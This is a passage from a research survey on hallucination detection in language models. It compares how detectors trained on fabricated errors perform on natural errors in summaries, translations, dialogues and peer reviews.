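The study compared just two detectors, whose ranking could only hold or reverse, so its result is much weaker evidence than a stable ranking among many. The study also does not show which kind of error was harder to detect, because it measured them differently. The injected part tests whether a detector can identify the error in items that all contain one, while the natural part also tests whether it avoids flagging correct items.

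OptArgus's lead on natural errors may come mostly from raising fewer false alarms. The single-call detector reported an error in 51.7% of the clean items, and OptArgus in 14.7%. If these rates also apply to correct items in the natural part, and 30% of the natural items are hallucinated, the published F1 scores imply that the single-call detector caught about 78% of the hallucinated items and OptArgus about 60%.

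The true share differs from 30%, but the counts for each category put it between 18% and 39%, assuming every hallucinated item has at least one category label. OptArgus would have the lower recall at every share in that range that is consistent with the figures. This is only a rough check, because the false-alarm rates could well be different on solutions written by language models. But it suggests that a developer who mainly wanted to catch errors might rank the two detectors in the opposite order.

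### Evidence from text

Paired evidence on ordinary text is thinner. For HaluCheck, the benchmark of planted errors in English and Chinese, Qiu and colleagues ran 14 prompted models on their own benchmark and on sets of natural errors. The two are not strictly paired, because the natural errors come from other datasets with broadly similar tasks: 400 texts and 693 records of AI agents. These are the rank correlations between the two:

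| Material | F1 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | How often the model answers "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| English text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| English agent records | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The models' order by F1 is similar for both kinds of error on text, but less so on agent records. The correlation by accuracy for agents is low and not statistically significant, perhaps partly because the models score so close together. On HaluCheck's English agent records, 13 of the 14 models have an accuracy between 65.8% and 72.4%, so small differences decide their order. The last column also shows that models that are cautious on one kind of error tend strongly to be cautious on the other. Some of the agreement between the two orders may reflect how readily a model commits to a verdict, as with recall on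 image captions.

Qiu and colleagues drew some of the natural text from a dataset called FAVA, which Belikova and Rykov classify as synthetic because its errors were injected. If that classification is right, part of the comparison is between two sets of fabricated errors. The agent records come from a different dataset, so this would not affect the bottom row.

Other work on text matches the material more closely but tests fewer detectors on both kinds of error. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) used the same three tasks for both kinds: summarising news, replying in a conversation and describing restaurants. Llama-2-13B produced the natural errors, and annotators marked them. The fabricated errors in news summaries came from an existing set of edited human summaries.

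For the other two tasks, the team changed the source and left the human-written response alone. In one example, the response calls Clowns a pub, but the altered restaurant record no longer includes that fact. This method avoids the clues found in HaluEval because correct and hallucinated responses are both unedited human text, so their length and style need not differ.

The detectors were probes on Llama-2-13B's activations. These are their F1 scores when the training and test items contained the same kind of error, with the score for flagging everything in brackets:

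| Task | Natural errors | Fabricated errors |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 (0.44) | 0.86 (0.67) |
| Conversation | 0.94 (0.82) | 0.95 (0.67) |
| Restaurants | 0.90 (0.70) | 0.99 (0.67) |

The probes scored higher on fabricated errors in all three tasks. For summaries, prevalence explains about half of the difference, because only 28% of the natural summaries are hallucinated, compared with 50% of the fabricated set. If the probe's precision and recall on natural errors were both 0.75, the same true and false positive rates on a balanced set would raise F1 from 0.75 to 0.81. In the other two tasks, hallucinations are more common in the natural set, which would raise the scores on natural errors, so the fabricated errors do seem easier to detect. The experiment does not test whether detectors rank the same on both kinds of error, because CH-Wang and colleagues scored the other methods,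 including ChatGPT as a judge, only on natural errors.

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) tested ten automatic measures of summary quality on both planted and naturally occurring errors. The measures came from several families, and some were designed to check facts. The team planted one, two or three errors in human-written summaries, using error types they had found in machine-written ones. They then annotated 250 machine-written summaries from each of two collections and checked whether a measure's score fell as the number of errors rose.

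FEQA, which generates questions about a summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers, did very well on the planted errors. Its average score on one-sentence news summaries fell from 27.87 to 15.81 as the team planted three wrong names or other entities. But its scores had almost no relation to the number of errors in machine-written summaries from the same collection (the correlation was 0.04, and a useful measure would have a clearly negative one). BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, fell less on planted errors but had the strongest correlation with natural ones, at −0.17.

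The ten measures can be ranked on planted entity errors by how far their scores fell, as a share of the gap between the scores for a correct summary and an unrelated one. This ranking has a correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking on natural errors. The comparison is rough, because with 250 summaries each measure's correlation with natural errors has a margin of error of about 0.12, and most of these correlations cannot be distinguished from each other or from zero. The weakest measures were easier to identify, and Gabriel and colleagues found that measures that failed on planted errors generally failed on natural ones too.

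### Whether order depends on the family of detector

The ranking of detectors was most stable in studies that compared prompted models with one another. It changed more in GO FIGURE and in work related to TRIVIA+, where the relative ranks of judges, consistency detectors and a fine-tuned model changed. One hypothesis is that replacing natural errors with fabricated ones tends to preserve the ranking within a family of detectors but not across families.

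This is plausible because prompted judges all read the same text and depend on much the same abilities, such as knowing facts and comparing an answer with its source, so a stronger model should be better at finding either kind of error. But when different kinds of detectors are compared, fabrication can help one kind more than another. For example, the answer lengths in HaluEval probably help trained detectors but not judges.

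In simplified form, the score of detector d from family f on a set of errors B is

S(d, B) = a(d) + h(B) + g(f, B),

where a is the detector's general ability, h is how easy the errors are for everyone, and g is the advantage that this set gives to the whole family. Two detectors from the same family have the same h and g, so only their abilities decide which is ahead. Between families, a difference in g can reverse the order. Suppose a judge's ability is 0.05 higher than a fine-tuned detector's, but fabricated errors give the fine-tuned detector an advantage of 0.15. The judge will lead by 0.05 on natural errors and trail by 0.10 on fabricated ones.

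The formula assumes that every member of a family gains equally, which is probably not quite true. Two probes may depend on length to different degrees, and a judge from the same company as the model that planted the errors may have an advantage over other judges. Even among prompted models, the ranking of the best caption detectors was not stable.

The evidence for the hypothesis is also confounded. The prompted models ranged from small open-weight models to some of the strongest available at the time, and such large differences in ability would keep their ranking fairly stable under almost any change. The comparisons between families mostly used separate benchmarks or had scores too close together. So the contrast may reflect the size of the differences between detectors, or the design of the studies, more than the families themselves.

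A direct test would need text with both natural and planted errors, and several detectors of similar strength from each family (judges, probes, consistency detectors and fine-tuned detectors). Researchers could then compare the rank correlation within each family with the correlation for pairs of detectors from different families. If the two were about equal, the hypothesis would be wrong. Belikova and Rykov call more generally for controlled tests of how well detectors perform when benchmark construction changes.

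## Studies that train detectors on induced errors and test them on natural ones

In a transfer study, researchers train a detector on induced errors and then test it on natural ones. The detector should still work on the natural errors if it has learned to recognise errors themselves, rather than signs of how the induced ones were made.

A detector trained on answers in which someone has changed a highway number may learn to compare numbers with the passage. It should then also catch a model that writes the wrong highway number by mistake, but it may miss an answer that puts a junction in the wrong place, because it never learned to check locations. If it instead learned that false answers are long, it will fail when true and false answers have similar lengths. A drop in score on natural errors can therefore mean that the detector learned an artifact, or that it learned a real skill that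 doesn't cover the new errors. A good score on natural errors is easier to interpret, as long as the same model did worse before training.

### Rule-made errors in news summaries

The earliest evidence comes from news summarisation between 2019 and 2022, when the systems under test were much weaker than current ones. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a detector, FactCC, on sentences from news articles. They made the false versions using rules that swapped a name, number or pronoun for another, or added or removed "not". The correct versions were the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating them into another language and back.

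The team labelled 503 sentences written by ten summarisation systems and tested FactCC on them. Its balanced accuracy was 74.15%, where chance is 50%. The same base model scored 51.5% after training on a large existing dataset for logical inference, and 52.1% after training on one for fact-checking. Training on fabricated errors designed for the task therefore worked much better than training on examples from related tasks.

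Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured how much accuracy such detectors lose on natural errors. They made one training set with FactCC's rules and another by taking a paraphrasing model's tenth-best paraphrase of a correct summary and labelling any new information in it as false. They trained three detectors on each set, for two collections of news articles: CNN/Daily Mail, whose summaries stay close to the article's wording, and XSum, whose one-sentence summaries reword it heavily. They also trained the detectors on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy.

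| Training errors | Test errors | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Fabricated, held out | 91.2–97.8% | 94.3–97.9% |
| Fabricated | Natural | 64.4–76.7% | 50.9–54.2% |
| Natural, from XSum | Natural | 55.9% at best | 65.6–78.7% |

On XSum, detectors that were almost perfect on fabricated errors were barely better than chance on natural ones. Goyal and Durrett attribute this to differences in the types of error. In a sample of XSum summaries by BART, a leading summariser at the time, 60% of the errors added information that the article lacked. Errors in CNN/Daily Mail summaries mostly combined details from the article wrongly. FactCC's rules produce errors closer to these by replacing a name with another from the same article, and the detectors transferred better to CNN/Daily Mail.

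The bottom row shows that detectors trained on natural errors can also transfer poorly. Those trained on XSum's natural errors did worse on CNN/Daily Mail than those trained on fabricated errors. Within XSum, however, a detector trained on some systems' summaries worked well on another system's, with accuracy between 74.1% and 85.3%. How closely the training errors resemble the test errors seems to matter more than whether a person, a rule or a model made them.

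Two details of the experiment affect the comparison. Goyal and Durrett used human-labelled summaries to choose which version of each detector to test on CNN/Daily Mail. During training, accuracy on held-out fabricated errors rose steadily while accuracy on natural errors fluctuated, so a developer with only fabricated errors would not have known when to stop training. On XSum, the natural training and test items came from the same annotation project, so a detector trained on the natural training items could learn the annotators' standard for what counts as unsupported, as well as how to find errors.

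The natural test sets soon became outdated too. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average balanced accuracy of nine detectors was 72.6% on summaries from the oldest systems and 59.8% on those from the newest. The detectors also ranked differently on the two groups, with a rank correlation of only 0.40, calculated from the published scores. QAFactEval fell from first to fifth, and QuestEval rose from last to third.

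These nine detectors were trained in different ways, so AggreFact does not isolate the effect of fabricated training errors. But FactCC's test sentences came from the oldest group of systems, which often made obvious mistakes. FactCC would probably have scored lower than 74% on summaries from newer systems.

### Provoked and natural errors in translation

Machine translation researchers distinguished induced from natural errors early, because their systems rarely hallucinated. One kind of induced error is the hallucination under perturbation, which *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) defines as a much worse translation that results from a slight change to the input, such as a misspelling.

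Provoked and natural hallucinations may have different causes, so a detector that works on one kind could miss the other. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) linked provoked hallucinations to unusual training examples that a model had memorised, and natural ones to noise in the training data.

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) tested existing detection methods on natural errors. They trained a German-to-English system and used it to translate about 1.3 million clean sentences. Professional translators then labelled 3,415 translations that at least one method had scored as suspicious, and found 294 hallucinations.

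Most of the earlier methods did badly. One rule, which other researchers had used on text unlike a system's training data, flagged only 2 of the 1.3 million translations. The average log-probability that the system gave to its own words was one of the simplest methods and the best of those that needed no reference translation. The 294 hallucinations exclude any that all the methods missed, so the results are more useful for comparing the methods than for measuring their recall.

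Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, report that a detector trained on induced hallucinations also worked on natural ones. They misspelled words, capitalised words or inserted a random token in 50,000 sentences, and kept 2,200 cases in which a reasonable translation turned into an unrelated one. They then measured how much each source word contributed to the good and bad translations. In the hallucinated translations, the contributions were concentrated in a few source words, which stayed the same as the translation went on.

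Xu and colleagues designed a detector around these two patterns and tested it on hand-labelled translations of unaltered text. The detector beat those based on large pretrained models in both language pairs. The errors used to find the patterns were induced, but the translation system itself made them, and they were as severe as the natural errors in the test.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about fabricated errors. Earlier researchers had forced a system to continue from a random opening and found that it then relied less on the source. In Xu and colleagues' elicited errors, the system relied on the source slightly more than usual, so a detector that treated low reliance as a sign of error would have looked for the wrong sign.

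### A recent translation detector without a natural test

In *Fact over Fiction* (October 2026), Obeysekara and Jayatilleke continued this work with translation from Sinhala to English. They corrupted correct English translations by swapping names, changing numbers, substituting antonyms, exchanging subjects and objects, or regenerating the sentence with high randomness. Their fine-tuned detector reached a word-level F1 of 0.841 on fabricated errors and a sentence-level AUROC of 0.970.

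They then tested whether the detector used the Sinhala source. When they removed the source from the test items, AUROC fell to 0.507, which is chance. But a new detector trained without the source reached 0.850. The corruptions had therefore left strong clues in the English text, which removing the source only at test time would not have revealed. Chundru and Biswas relied on that weaker test for HaluEval.

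The detector given the source still did better than the one without it, so it had learned more than the clues. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran it on 1,485 translations from each of eight systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 per system, but nobody labelled these translations, so it is unknown whether the detector can find natural errors. In the fabricated test set, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct translations. At that rate, it would flag about 67 of 1,485 translations even if all were correct. The two systems with the fewest flags had 51 and 70, so those flags could all be false alarms.

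Tuning on fabricated errors may also have led the team to discard a useful signal. They combined the detector with two other scores and chose the weights that worked best on fabricated errors. The system's log-probability, the best signal in Guerreiro and colleagues' natural data, received a weight of zero. Log-probability alone reached an AUROC of 0.880, but it added little to a detector trained on the same kinds of error. It might add more on natural errors.

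### Changing the model that writes the errors

An easier test is to change the language model that fabricates the errors. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) did this with six models and three collections of conversations. They instructed each model to write nonsensical replies, irrelevant replies and replies that confused one entity with another, all in the style of the correct replies.

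Detectors tested on errors from the same model that wrote their training data averaged F1 scores of 0.920, 0.932 and 0.963 on the three collections. On errors from the other models, the overall average fell to 0.846. Training on errors from several models raised it to 0.878, without increasing the amount of training data. Detectors trained on errors generated with HaluEval's method averaged 0.760.

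These scores are less impressive than they look if the test sets had the same mix as the full datasets, in which 75% of the replies were hallucinated. Flagging every reply would then give an F1 of 0.857, slightly more than the average across models. The comparison is uncertain because Xie and colleagues may have calculated F1 differently, for instance by averaging over both classes.

Mixing the sources improved detection of confused entities on all three collections when that type of error was missing from training. On one collection, leaving confused entities out lowered F1 on those errors from 0.858 to 0.451 with training data from one model, but only from 0.829 to 0.762 with mixed data. When nonsensical or irrelevant replies were the missing type, however, detectors trained on mixed data scored 0.01 to 0.07 lower than those trained on one model's errors. All the test errors were fabricated,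 so the study shows that mixing makes a detector less dependent on patterns in one model's errors, but not that it helps with natural errors.

### Peer reviews with 20 natural errors

The most direct recent test is in *HalluPeer*, published in September 2026, which trained detectors on altered human-written reviews from the ICLR conference. A language model had rewritten sentences in these reviews so that they misrepresented the paper under review, using error types from a detailed taxonomy. Another check removed rewrites that kept the original meaning. *HalluPeer* then tested the detectors on 1,161 unaltered reviews from another conference, NeurIPS, in which two experts had found 20 errors without using a detector.

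| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted only | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors while flagging 22.1% of the other reviews. This is good evidence that it had learned something about errors. A detector that recognised only machine-edited sentences would have flagged reviews with and without natural errors at about the same rate, because neither contained machine edits, and would have had almost no chance of finding all 20.

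Training also helped compared with prompting the same model. After training, Qwen3-32B raised 85 fewer false alarms, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. It also found one more error, but that could easily be luck. The smaller Qwen model found more errors and raised fewer false alarms after training.

But training helped much less on the natural errors than on fabricated ones. On fabricated NeurIPS reviews, according to the published scores, it raised Qwen3-32B's recall from 61% to 85% and lowered its false-alarm rate from about 35% to 13%. The gap between recall and false-alarm rate grew by about 46 percentage points, compared with 12 on the natural reviews. Part of the reason is that the prompted model already found 19 of the 20 natural errors, which left little room for improvement. The experts may also have found mainly the obvious errors.

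This comparison is rough because the two tests may have differed in other ways. GPT-OSS-120B raised false alarms on around 80% of the clean reviews in the fabricated test but on 33% of those in the natural test. Human reviewers made the natural errors, so the result shows transfer from a model's fabricated errors to people's mistakes, not to a model's own mistakes.

### Precision when errors are rare

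Even a detector that transfers well can be hard to use when errors are rare. With prevalence p, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. On a balanced benchmark, 90% of its flags are right. At HalluPeer's prevalence of 1.7%, 1,000 reviews contain 17 errors. The detector catches about 15 of them but also flags about 98 of the 983 correct reviews, so its precision is about 13%. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for half its flags to be right.

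The same calculation explains most of the fall in the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B's F1, from 0.86 on fabricated reviews to 0.14 on natural ones. F1 would have fallen to about 0.18 even if the model's recall and false-alarm rate had stayed the same. The rest came from the false-alarm rate rising from about 13% to 22%.

Some of those false alarms could be errors that the experts missed, but probably not many. In a separate check, experts inspected 200 items that a fine-tuned detector had flagged in a larger set of reviews and confirmed only 11 (5.5%). Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

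Low precision matters less if the detector is only used to choose which reviews a person should read. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B narrowed 1,161 reviews to 272 without missing any known errors, which would save an editor about three quarters of the checking. At that precision, a detector that corrected reviews automatically would do far more harm than good.

A detector that finds 18 of the 20 errors has a measured recall of 90%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Even for a detector that finds all 20, the lower limit is about 83%. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17, which gives an interval from 62% to 97%, so there are too few errors to tell whether it would miss more than the fine-tuned model. The false-alarm rates are much more reliable because they come from 1,141 reviews, and Claude's is clearly lower.

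### What the successful transfers share

FactCC on CNN/Daily Mail, the translation detector by Xu and colleagues and HalluPeer's fine-tuned models all kept at least part of their detection ability on natural errors. In each case, the induced errors were similar in kind to the natural ones. Kryściński and colleagues based their rules on a study of what summarisers got wrong. Xu and colleagues collected the severe failures they wanted to detect. HalluPeer's fabricated errors are small misstatements of a paper, similar to those real reviewers make, such as naming the model Phi-3 when the paper used Phi-2.

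In all three studies, each incorrect text had a correct counterpart from the same or nearly the same source, so a detector could not tell the two apart by topic alone. This pairing is not enough for transfer, because Goyal and Durrett did much the same for XSum and their detectors failed there. The main difference was that XSum's natural errors often added new information, which FactCC's rules seldom did. *PARALLAX* also suggests that a detector's success depends on which datasets it is trained and tested on, since a probe's transfer scores varied widely between pairs of datasets.

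Three successes are too few to establish a rule, and they involve different tasks and measures. A better test would vary how closely the induced error types match the natural ones while keeping the texts and the detector fixed. Researchers could also add a small number of natural errors to a large fabricated set. Training on Goyal and Durrett's 2,000 human-labelled summaries improved detection on XSum far more than training on 40,000 or more fabricated examples, so even a few hundred might help. Researchers should compare the mixture with the natural examples alone to check whether the fabricated ones contribute to any improvement.
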